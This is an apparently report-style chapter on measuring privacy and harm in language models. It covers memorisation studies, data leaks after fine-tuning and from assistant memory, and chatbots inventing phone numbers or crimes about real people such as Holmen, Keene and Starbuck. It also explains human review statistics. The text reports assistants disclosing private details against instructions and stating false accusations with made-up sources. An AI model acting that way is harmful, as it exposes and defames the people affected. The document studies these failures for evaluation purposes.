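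*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports that a membership inference test scored more than 0.96 on several models. Across the paper's main experiments, however, the same method scored only 0.54 at predicting which training secrets a model would write out. *The Model's Language Matters* (Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, 2025) reports an accuracy of only 50 to 59 percent in telling training texts from other texts, using small medical models in four languages. Membership inference is therefore a poor substitute for trying to extract the data. It can still reveal something private by itself, since knowing that a person's record was in an addiction clinic's dataset suggests that the person was a patient there.

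### Remembering or guessing?

A model that completes an email address correctly may have guessed it. Given the name Maria Lopez, anyone might try maria.lopez@gmail.com. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often mistook such guesses for memorisation.

One study tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. All three had trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check what text the models had seen. They took passages from mC4 that contained a name, an email address and a phone number. They gave each model the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number and had it continue the text with the most likely token at each step.

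The team then measured how much of the target was already in the prompt. Their overlap score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the target share, divided by the length of the target, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. For example, if the prompt is "Contact Maria Lopez at" and the target is maria.lopez@gmail.com, all ten letters of "marialopez" are in the prompt, so that part scores 1. "Gmail" shares only "ma" with the prompt, so it scores 0.4. The overlap is (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.4) / 15, or 0.8.

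The 13-billion-parameter model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08 percent of about 49,000 prompts) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 percent). The smaller models completed fewer. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct numbers followed a fax number or office extension that differed by only a digit or two. Among email prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero, though the detailed results include a few exceptions, such as a Belarusian email address with no overlap.

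The team also tried prompts that gave only a person's name, or the name and one contact detail. The largest model produced the right email address for 0.06 percent of these prompts, and about 80 percent of the correct addresses the models produced were at Gmail. The team then tested 16,826 examples with email addresses that were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model completed these about as often as the ones it had trained on. This is the strongest evidence that the model was guessing, since it can't have memorized addresses that weren't in its training data.

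When the team simply asked for lists of contact details, the largest model produced 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that the team counted as real, a rate of about 0.3 percent for each. The team considers this negligible, and many of the outputs were generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service". Their membership tests in 25 of the languages did little better than chance, with AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60.

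These results show that high success rates in older tests don't prove memorisation. A model may still have memorised a correct completion with high overlap, since an address can be both memorised and easy to guess. A person who receives unwanted calls is harmed whether the model memorised their contact details or guessed them. The distinction matters more for estimating how much risk the model adds, because a stranger could guess a name-based Gmail address without its help but couldn't guess a random phone number.

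### Leaks after fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues studied only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge range of text. Companies often then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset such as customer emails or patient records. Personal data can leak much more readily from fine-tuning than from pretraining.

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about one to two billion parameters on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each appeared 1 to 50 times in the data, and training went through the data three times. The team then gave the models the text before each address or number and recorded how often the models produced the correct one.

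Repetition greatly increased leakage, but the number of repetitions it took varied between models. Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16 percent of the secrets that appeared five times, 64 percent of those that appeared ten times and 95 percent of those that appeared 20 times. Google's Gemma 2 2B leaked 88 percent at ten appearances. Gemma 3 1B leaked almost nothing at ten appearances but 62 percent at 50. VaultGemma 1B, which Google pretrained with a method designed to protect privacy, still leaked 46 percent at 50 appearances.

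Some secrets might be easier to guess than others, so the team repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at every repetition level. The model output none of them after one appearance, 36 percent after five and 90 percent after ten. The prompts were the same each time, so guessing from cues can't explain the rise.

Szep and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of times a name appeared in their hospital data explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team made the training updates about ten times larger. Fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number of names the team could extract from the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

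The difference in training tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. Noor's team trained the models to write the missing address or number. In the hospital study, names appeared only in the input, so the models never had to write them. This fits the canary experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which the model memorized a secret when it had to produce the secret without seeing it. A company that wants to know its risk should therefore count how often each person's details appear and check whether the training task requires the model to write them.

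The near-zero recovery after pretraining and the 95 percent recovery after fine-tuning are compatible because the experiments differed. The first tested three multilingual models on web text, with one attempt per prompt. The second tested one small model that had been trained to output each secret, with 60 exposures to each. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models.

### Leaks from the context

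Leaks from the context are easier to test for in one respect, because the tester controls what the model has access to. The tester fills an assistant's memory or inbox with invented facts, assigns a task, and writes down which facts the recipient should and shouldn't get. The detector then checks the assistant's message for facts the recipient shouldn't get. This criterion follows contextual integrity, since the same fact can be allowed in one task and forbidden in another.

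*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to test models acting as agents, for example by writing messages on a user's behalf. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39 percent, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so a questionnaire about privacy norms can make an assistant look safer than it is.

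*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with long-term memory. Each fictional user had more than 100 personal attributes, each necessary for some tasks but inappropriate to disclose in others. Testing more tasks and repeating prompts revealed more leaks. GPT-5 inappropriately disclosed 0.1 percent of the attributes after one task, 9.6 percent after 40 tasks, and 25 percent when each prompt for those 40 tasks was run five times.

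Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates may not hold today. Leaks still happen, though. Meta's Muse agent, for example, gave a seller's home address to a buyer. Sellers sometimes want buyers to have their address, so recognising this message as a leak required knowing that the seller had not agreed to share it.

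## Invented personal details and false claims about real people

A language model can harm someone with information it has made up. It may invent an identifier, such as a phone number, that happens to belong to a real person, who then gets calls meant for somebody else. It may also make a false statement about a real person, for example that they are in prison.

In 2025, Barry Smethurst, in Britain, asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number, according to *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public record of AI incidents. The Guardian reported that the number belonged to a property executive in Oxfordshire and also appeared on his company's website. The assistant may have copied it from there or made up a plausible helpline number that happened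 to be his.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed on his behalf. But the reply gave his home town and number of sons correctly, which makes it hard to dismiss the story as being about another man with the same name.

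Models invent such stories because they write likely continuations of text. A biography usually follows the question "Who is this person?", so a model is likely to write one even if it has learned almost nothing about the name. A model can also attach real events to the wrong person. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a journalist whom ChatGPT described as a criminal because it confused him with the court cases he had long reported on.

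### Why ordinary detectors miss both

A scanner for personal information would flag both the train company's real helpline and the executive's number, so a tester who dismissed helpline flags as harmless would also miss the mistake. When the user asks for a particular organisation's number, the tester can compare the reply with the organisation's official numbers. That check would have caught the WhatsApp error, but it doesn't work for open questions such as "Who should I call?"

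False statements are even harder for a toxicity classifier to detect when they are politely worded. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that one overview stated, "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." The sentence contains no insult, slur or threat, and would be acceptable in an article about someone who really was serving a life sentence there.

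An LLM judge might recognise the error if its training data included information about Keene. The data is unlikely to include anything about Holmen, and the judge may have learned the same false association as the model it is grading. A detector needs information from outside the text to catch either statement reliably.

### Contact details from a 2022 chatbot

In an early large test, Perez and colleagues checked a DeepMind chatbot for invented contact details. A second language model wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and a regular expression extracted the numbers from the chatbot's replies. The team did the same for other identifiers, including email addresses and US Social Security numbers, then searched the chatbot's training data for each one.

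| Identifier | Replies containing one | Distinct identifiers | Found in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 (17%) |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 (13%) |
| Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 (4%) |

Coincidence can't explain most of the phone matches. If the training data contained 10 million different phone numbers and the chatbot picked its numbers at random from the 10 billion possible ten-digit strings, about one in 1,000 would match by chance, or roughly three of the 2,790. Chance would produce somewhat more matches than that, because a chatbot tends to generate realistic area codes, but hardly as many as 479.

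A match alone doesn't show that the output was harmful. About 200 of the 479 phone numbers were helplines for suicide prevention, poison control, government agencies and businesses, and 31 of the 32 matching Social Security numbers were apparently fakes such as 123-45-6789. The context in which the chatbot gave a number mattered more. It sometimes gave helpline numbers correctly, especially those that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data, but it almost always misused numbers that appeared fewer than 100 times, for instance by presenting a hospital's number as its own. Such misuse is harmful even when the number is a public helpline, because misdirected calls delay people who need help.

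The clearest privacy risk came from identifiers that appeared only once in the training data: 72 phone numbers, including real mobile numbers, and 130 email addresses. Perez and colleagues recommended blocking any generated phone number that is rare in the training data.

A phone number that never appears in the training data can still belong to someone. The search found no match for 2,311 of the chatbot's phone numbers. If phone companies had assigned half the numbers in the relevant ranges, and the chatbot's inventions were spread evenly over those ranges, about 1,150 of the unmatched numbers would belong to someone. One half is an assumption, but any invented number in a realistic format has some chance of being in use. The chance varies more for email addresses. The chatbot made up gopher@gopher.ai, while an invented address that combines a common name with a large email provider may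 well have an owner.

The search helps to show whether the model reproduced something from its training data, but not whether a stranger will get the call. To find that out, a tester has to check whether the number is in service and whether it belongs to the person or business named in the reply. The tester can do this with a directory or a phone company's records without disturbing anyone, whereas calling the numbers would cause the nuisance the test is meant to prevent.

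Real phone numbers can also be out of date. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes getting an old address and an old phone number from ChatGPT. Phone companies reassign numbers, so a number that was once correct can send callers to a stranger. A search of the training data would find a match and miss this problem.

### Checking one claim at a time

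A reply about a person usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. The usual remedy is to split the reply into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The tester or a language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, with names in place of "he" or "she". A checker then searches for evidence and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence. The share of supported claims is the reply's factual precision.

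ChatGPT's reply about Holmen contains at least eight claims about him. Three are correct: he is Norwegian, his home town is Trondheim, and he has three sons. The other five are false: that two of his sons died in a pond, that a court convicted him of murdering them, that it also convicted him of attempting to murder the third, that it sentenced him to 21 years, and that the media covered the case widely. Factual precision is therefore three out of eight, or 38 percent.

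An average like this can hide the worst errors. A biography with 39 correct claims and one invented murder conviction has a factual precision of 97.5 percent, while one with 36 correct claims and four slightly wrong dates scores 90 percent, even though it is far less harmful. A check for harm to real people should therefore count serious accusations separately from other mistakes.

Claims about private individuals are hard to check this way because little is published about them. Newspapers don't report that someone has not committed a crime, so a checker that looks up Holmen will probably find nothing. That result could also mean that the claim is true but obscure. Finding no record of someone's first job is only weak evidence that a claim about it is false, but reports of a double murder that supposedly shocked a whole country would be easy to find, so their absence is strong evidence that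 it didn't happen.

The checker also has to open any source that the reply cites, because the source may not exist or may not support the claim. Keene alleges that Google's summary cited Wikipedia for his supposed life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim. The American activist Robby Starbuck, who is also suing Google, alleges that its chatbot backed false accusations against him with made-up sources.

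Small error rates add up over many claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, each independently, a biography with 20 claims, all true, has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Serious falsehoods are also rare, which lowers precision. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false and the same checker catches 90 percent of them, it flags 18 false claims and 49 true ones. Only 27 percent of its flags are correct, so a person has to review them before anyone reports a rate of false claims.

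### Asking the same question again

A tester without a reference source can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Models tend to repeat facts they have learned but change the details when they are guessing, so claims that appear in only a few answers are suspect.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly works best for catching false claims that it makes only occasionally. It tends to miss persistent ones, which reach more people. Suppose the tester asks five times and trusts only claims that appear in at least three of the replies. A false claim that the model makes 20 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance of passing this test, while one that it makes 80 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance.

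Starbuck's lawsuit against Google contains apparent examples of both invented personal details and false claims about a real person. The judge's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025. He alleges that all are false, and Google has not argued that any are true. His supposed criminal convictions changed between statements, from breach of a restraining order to an assault in 2001 to a guilty plea after a shooting. Comparing answers would probably have exposed these, but it might have missed the claim that he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which appeared in four statements on four different days.

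Asking another company's model might not have exposed that claim as false. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Meta chatbot had also falsely stated that Starbuck took part in the riot. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text and can acquire the same false association. A list of statements chosen for a lawsuit can't show how often either model made the claim, because nobody has published how many questions led to it.

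### Choosing whose names to test

A test limited to celebrities covers only the people a model has learned most about, so a panel of names should include private individuals too. Most of them can't be checked against an encyclopaedia. The best way to include them is to recruit volunteers, who can supply the correct facts and agree to let the tester look for accusations against them. Asking a chatbot about strangers without their consent creates new records of any false claims it makes about them. Holmen's original conversation with ChatGPT still exists, even though newer versions can search the web.

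The panel should also include court reporters, lawyers, witnesses and crime victims, because their names often appear near descriptions of crimes. Keene fits this pattern, since he is known for his part in a criminal investigation. Invented names are also useful. If nobody has the name, any biography must be fabricated, and the tester can recognize this without a reference source. The tester should first search for the name to check that no real person has it.

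The test questions need to vary too. Keene alleges that a question about his net worth produced the answer that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". A tester who asked only "Who is this?" or "Has this person committed a crime?" could miss such a reply. The tester should also run the questions with web search on and off, because search can correct a false association or introduce one from an inaccurate page.

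Panels have to be large to find rare errors. If a model invents a crime for one private person in 500, a random panel of 100 people has an 82 percent chance of including nobody affected. In a population of ten million, the same rate would mean that the model falsely accuses 20,000 people when asked about them.

### Privacy, accuracy or defamation?

A false claim about a person can count as a privacy harm, an accuracy failure or defamation, and evaluators will measure different things depending on which view they adopt.

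The concept of privacy fits invented identifiers better than false accusations. If a stranger gets someone's phone number without their consent, that person has lost control of it, regardless of where the digits came from. Under contextual integrity, a leak moves information out of the setting in which somebody shared it, but an invented murder was never shared in any setting. A tester who counted only true personal details would mark ChatGPT's reply about Holmen as harmful for revealing his home town and his three sons, but would ignore the invented murders. Testers still need one measurement from the privacy view, which is whether a reader could connect the reply to a particular person. An unusual name with the right home town clearly identifies someone, but a claim about "John Smith" may not.

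Holmen's complaint is based on the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors without delay. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, to restrict the company's use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT. But by June 2025 the Irish regulator had become the lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

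On this view, both a wrong date of birth and a false conviction count, so the standard is very broad. It also makes it important to check whether a correction works. Heise online reported that OpenAI, responding to an earlier noyb complaint about a date of birth, said it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the information. After a correction, a tester should therefore repeat the original question, reword it, ask for a short biography, and ask about the person's family or work. If the false claim disappears only for the original wording, the company has blocked a prompt and left the false association in the model.

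Defamation requires more than a false statement. In Delaware, where Starbuck sued, a plaintiff must show that the statement was defamatory, was about the plaintiff, reached a third party who would understand its defamatory meaning, and caused injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An output can show what the statement was and whom it was about, but finding out who else received it requires usage logs, and finding out who knew it was false requires company records.

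In July 2026 Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, so Starbuck can now seek evidence. The ruling didn't decide whether Google had defamed him, because at this stage Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations and ask only whether Starbuck could possibly win. Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own chatbot. Google objected that he was relying on software he described as a habitual source of falsehoods. Under the low standard for this stage, Adams let the figure stand because it might be right. An evaluator should not rely on it, since it is unverified chatbot output and Google's logs would be far better evidence.

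Companies often answer that they warn users about mistakes. In January 2026, Google argued in federal court in Illinois, in what appears to be Keene's case, that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). A similar defence helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court dismissed in May 2025, but that court had evidence about the warnings and about how the recipient came across the false claim. Adams had no such evidence and left the question for later. A judge let part of Keene's suit proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint the following month.

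The dispute over disclaimers matters for testing because a text file of outputs leaves them out. Testers who want to know whether readers would believe a claim should record the whole screen, including any warning and its position. They could then show it to readers and ask what they believed. A disclaimer may matter less when a company presents the text as its own answer. ASIS International (2026) reports that a Munich court rejected Google's argument that it wasn't responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to fraudulent schemes. The court found that the summaries did more than list links to other people's pages.

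Evaluators can also measure how long false claims continue after a complaint. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in his suit came after those letters. Keene says that false claims about him continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. To measure this delay, a tester can log the date of a complaint, repeat the same questions every week, and record when the claim stops appearing. The result is relevant to the GDPR's duty to correct errors and to what a company knew.

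Defamation law is the best guide to which errors matter most in a harm check, because it separates a false claim of a murder conviction from a wrong birthday. However, a tester who sees only outputs can't apply its tests of knowledge and injury. A workable rule is to count an output as harmful if it states as fact that an identifiable real person did something seriously discreditable and no reliable source supports the claim. This rule will sometimes flag a true accusation that the checker can't verify, such as a conviction reported only in an old local newspaper. Those errors are acceptable, because flagging only claims that can be disproved would allow false accusations against anyone whose innocence nobody has written about.

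## Manual review by human readers

In a manual review, people read a model's outputs and decide whether each one meets the harm criterion. Testers use reviews to measure harm directly and to check what automated detectors flag. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets. Most trusted human judgement more than automated scoring, but only eight reported using any human evaluation, and most mentioned no criteria for choosing the readers.

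### Running a review

The tester first draws a random sample from the outputs that the conclusion will cover. The first 200 outputs in a file are a poor substitute because they may all answer similar prompts. If the outputs are in several languages, the tester can sample each language separately to get more than two or three outputs in the rarer ones. The tester then weights the results by each language's share of all the outputs.

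Next, the tester writes a guideline that tells readers how to apply the criterion to borderline cases. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), for example, readers had to treat discussion of a risk as safe unless the reply recommended or normalised the dangerous action. To find unclear instructions, two or three people label about 50 outputs in a pilot, compare their answers, and rewrite any instructions they understood differently. The pilot labels shouldn't count towards the result, because they follow the earlier instructions.

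After training on further examples, the readers label the real sample independently, in random order and without knowing which model wrote each output. They also need to see the user's question, because a reply such as "Yes, all of them" can be harmless or hateful depending on the question.

When everyone has finished, the readers discuss the outputs they labelled differently, or a third person decides. The tester must calculate agreement from the labels given before this discussion, because afterwards all the labels match. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes typical disputes. Two doctoral researchers labelled 600 replies, as part of labelling work that took more than 300 hours. Sometimes they disagreed because one of them didn't know an obscure harmful term, which a discussion can easily fix.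 At other times they disagreed about how severe a sexual description was, which calls for a clearer rule. In fewer than 1 percent of cases, the right label depended on missing context, as with "You should go back to" followed by the name of a region. They labelled these cases harmless. This slightly lowers the measured harm rate, so a tester who makes the same choice should report it.

### Cohen's kappa

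The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs that two readers label the same way, but it is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose readers A and B each flag 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 10 of their flags coincide:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A doesn't flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose two readers, A and B, review the same 1,000 outputs and each flag 20, but B flags only half of the outputs that A flags. They still agree on 980 outputs, or 98 percent. If each had flagged 20 outputs at random, they would have agreed on about 96 percent.

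Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each reader flags 2% of outputs, then by chance both would flag an output with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both would leave it unflagged with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so pₑ = 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608. If they agree on 98% of outputs, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. Researchers often describe values above 0.6 as substantial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works for more than two readers, missing labels and rating scales.

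For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people read 1,050 replies from seven open models and judged whether each complied with a malicious request. One reader flagged 161 replies and the other 103. They agreed on 92.6 percent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.66.

Because kappa tends to fall when one label is rare, the team also reports an adjusted version, PABAK, of 0.85. PABAK assumes that chance agreement is always 50 percent, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. This makes it a poor guide for harm checks. If A and B had each flagged 20 replies with none in common, PABAK would still be 0.92, while kappa would be slightly below zero. The number of replies both readers flagged is more informative. The two readers in this study made 264 flags in total and disagreed on 78 replies, so both flagged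 (264 − 78) / 2 = 93 replies.

### Harmful outputs that both readers missed

The overlap between the harmful outputs that two readers find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch a second time.

In the example, B flagged 10 of the 20 outputs that A flagged, which suggests that B finds about half of all harmful outputs. Since B flagged 20 in total, the sample should contain about 40 harmful outputs. In general, the estimate is the product of the two readers' flag counts divided by the number of outputs both flagged, here 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together the readers found 30, so they probably missed about 10. Prevalence would then be 4 percent, twice the 2 percent that either reader alone would have reported.

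The estimate assumes that the readers' chances of finding a harmful output are independent. In practice, some outputs are easier for everyone to spot. Suppose the sample contains 8 blatant outputs that every reader finds and 72 subtle ones that each reader has a one-in-six chance of finding. On average, each reader would flag 8 + 12 = 20 outputs, and both would flag 8 + 2 = 10 of the same ones. The estimate would still be 40, but the true number would be 80.

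It also assumes that every flag is correct. If five of the flags made only by A and five made only by B were mistakes, the estimate would drop to 15 × 15 / 10, or about 23. Chance also affects the estimate more when the overlap is small. With 8 shared flags instead of 10, the estimate would be 50, and with 12 it would be about 33.

For the 1,050 replies, the method gives 161 × 103 / 93, or about 178 harmful replies, of which the readers found 171. The first reader flagged 68 replies that the second did not, while the second flagged only 10 that the first did not. The second reader may have missed many harmful replies, or the first may have had a lower threshold for harm. The formula assumes that the second reader missed them, which can't be checked from the counts.

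A more direct test is to mix in some outputs that the tester already knows are harmful. A reader who flags 12 of 20 planted outputs has a sensitivity of about 60 percent, provided the planted outputs are about as hard to spot as the other harmful ones.

### How much readers disagree

Readers usually agree more when the material is extreme. Chu and colleagues' two readers reached an alpha of 0.89 on severe violations, such as targeted harassment and graphic violence. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts from an existing safety dataset, those to which a classifier gave a 35 to 65 percent probability of being harmful, and had people label them again. Kappa between the readers was 0.55, and the new labels matched the original ones for only 72 percent of the prompts. Replies may be harder to label than prompts. In *BabelSafe*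 (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each item against a written rule. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's labels 88 percent of the time for simple prompts but only 73 percent for replies.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied how readers' backgrounds affect their judgements. They recruited 123 people of various ages, genders and ethnicities in the United States and had them all rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the other 104 people, about 60 percent were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

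Agreement within ethnic groups varied, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. Demographics seem to explain only a little of the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of just 0.24 for DICES and only a weak link between raters' demographics and their answers, so people from the same groups must have disagreed a lot. Demographics predicted ratings better in some of the paper's other datasets, including one on toxicity, so the DICES result may not apply to every kind of harm.

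The DICES team also compared the crowd's majority verdict with labels from Google's own safety experts. The two differed on 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent, only the experts found the conversation unsafe, and in 4 percent only the crowd did. These experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd overlooked, or they may have applied rules that most people don't share.

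Experts don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD.

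Reviewers agreed least on how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 on this scale, and another gave 163 of those replies a 2. The stricter psychiatrist said in an interview that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted replies that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

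### Error or information?

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between readers as error. They assume that each output has one correct label, that individual readers sometimes get it wrong, and that a majority vote or an average cancels out their mistakes. Some evidence supports this. In *BabelSafe*, the majority verdict of the ten readers matched the benchmark's label for 83 percent of replies, 10 percentage points more than individual readers did. However, the labels came from a language model, so a match doesn't prove that the majority was right. Careless raters like the 19 whom the DICES team removed do add errors, as do readers who don't recognise a slur.

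The opposing view, called perspectivism, treats disagreement as information about how people see the output. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which accepts that readers differ and may give some of them more weight but still produces one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps the full distribution of answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic text, cites research on a different language task in which disagreement persisted even as more people labelled each item. Random mistakes should cancel out with more readers, so persistent disagreement suggests that they are not the only cause.

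The choice between a majority vote and an average can completely change the result of a harm check. If 30 percent of readers find each of 100 outputs harmful, a majority vote gives a harm rate of 0 percent, while the average gives 30 percent. The majority vote is especially misleading if the 30 percent are the people the outputs insult. Averaging can also mislead, since the average of the psychiatrists' ratings of 4 and 2 is 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's standard.

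Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such differences, because they come from different clinical philosophies. That seems too pessimistic for a harm check. A guideline on whether a reply must explicitly mention that it comes from an AI would probably have removed most of the disagreement on that scale. The psychiatrists might still disagree about whether the rule was good, but the tester can settle that before labelling starts.

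How to treat disagreement between readers depends on the criterion. If readers are applying a written policy, a split verdict usually means that a reader made a mistake or that the policy is unclear, and the tester should find out which. If the criterion is whether people find an output offensive, the split is part of the result. If the question is factual, such as whether a phone number belongs to a private person, someone should look up the answer instead of taking a vote.

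Testers can also measure error separately from sincere disagreement. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes subjectivity, where a label depends on the reader's perspective, from reliability, where a reader is consistent whatever their perspective. To check reliability, a tester can show readers some of the same outputs again a week later. A reader who changes their answer has probably made a mistake at least once. Two readers who stick to opposite answers probably hold different views or understand the guideline differently. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from error. If testers publish every reader's labels along with the combined verdict, others can at least try to tell the two apart.

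### Estimating a group's view with an LLM

If the criterion is whether a particular group would object, the tester could ask a language model instead of recruiting members of the group. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that this can be more accurate than asking a few people. They used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of each relevant group had rated for toxicity, and had LLMs estimate what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women's views, one LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

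An LLM can estimate the percentage of women who would call a comment toxic about as accurately as a few women's answers can, because a few yes-or-no answers give a noisy estimate. Suppose the true figure is 60 percent. One woman's answer counts as either 100 percent or 0 percent, so the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. With four randomly chosen women, it falls to 0.06. An LLM that always answers 35 percent is off by 25 points, which gives about the same squared error (0.25² ≈ 0.06). With 50 women the error falls to about 0.005, but asking this LLM 50 times wouldn't reduce its error, because it gives the same answer every time.

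Amin and colleagues also found that one model's errors on the DICES data grew as the groups became more specific and were generally larger for smaller ethnic groups. People were better than most of the LLMs at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made estimates worse, because the models began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions. The team also accepts that the affected people need to take part in some decisions, however accurate the estimates are.

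An LLM estimate is therefore most useful when the group whose reactions it predicts is large and the alternative is two or three readers. Deciding whether an output breaks a written rule is a different task, and LLMs disagree on it too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two LLMs gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 percent of the samples in one dataset.

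### What readers can't verify

Some harms aren't visible in the text. A reader may not notice that code deletes files or contains a security flaw, so a specialist may have to test it in an isolated environment. Readers also can't tell from the text alone whether a person it names exists.

Readers may also lack the knowledge to judge what they see. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that only professionals could assess whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another, who worked abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between the two countries. None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

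A review should include a "can't tell" label for outputs that readers can't judge, and someone with the right tools or knowledge should check those outputs. If nobody can judge them, the tester should report how many there are. For example, if readers flag 3 percent of outputs and can't judge another 5 percent, the share they would have flagged with full information could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, even if all their other labels are correct.

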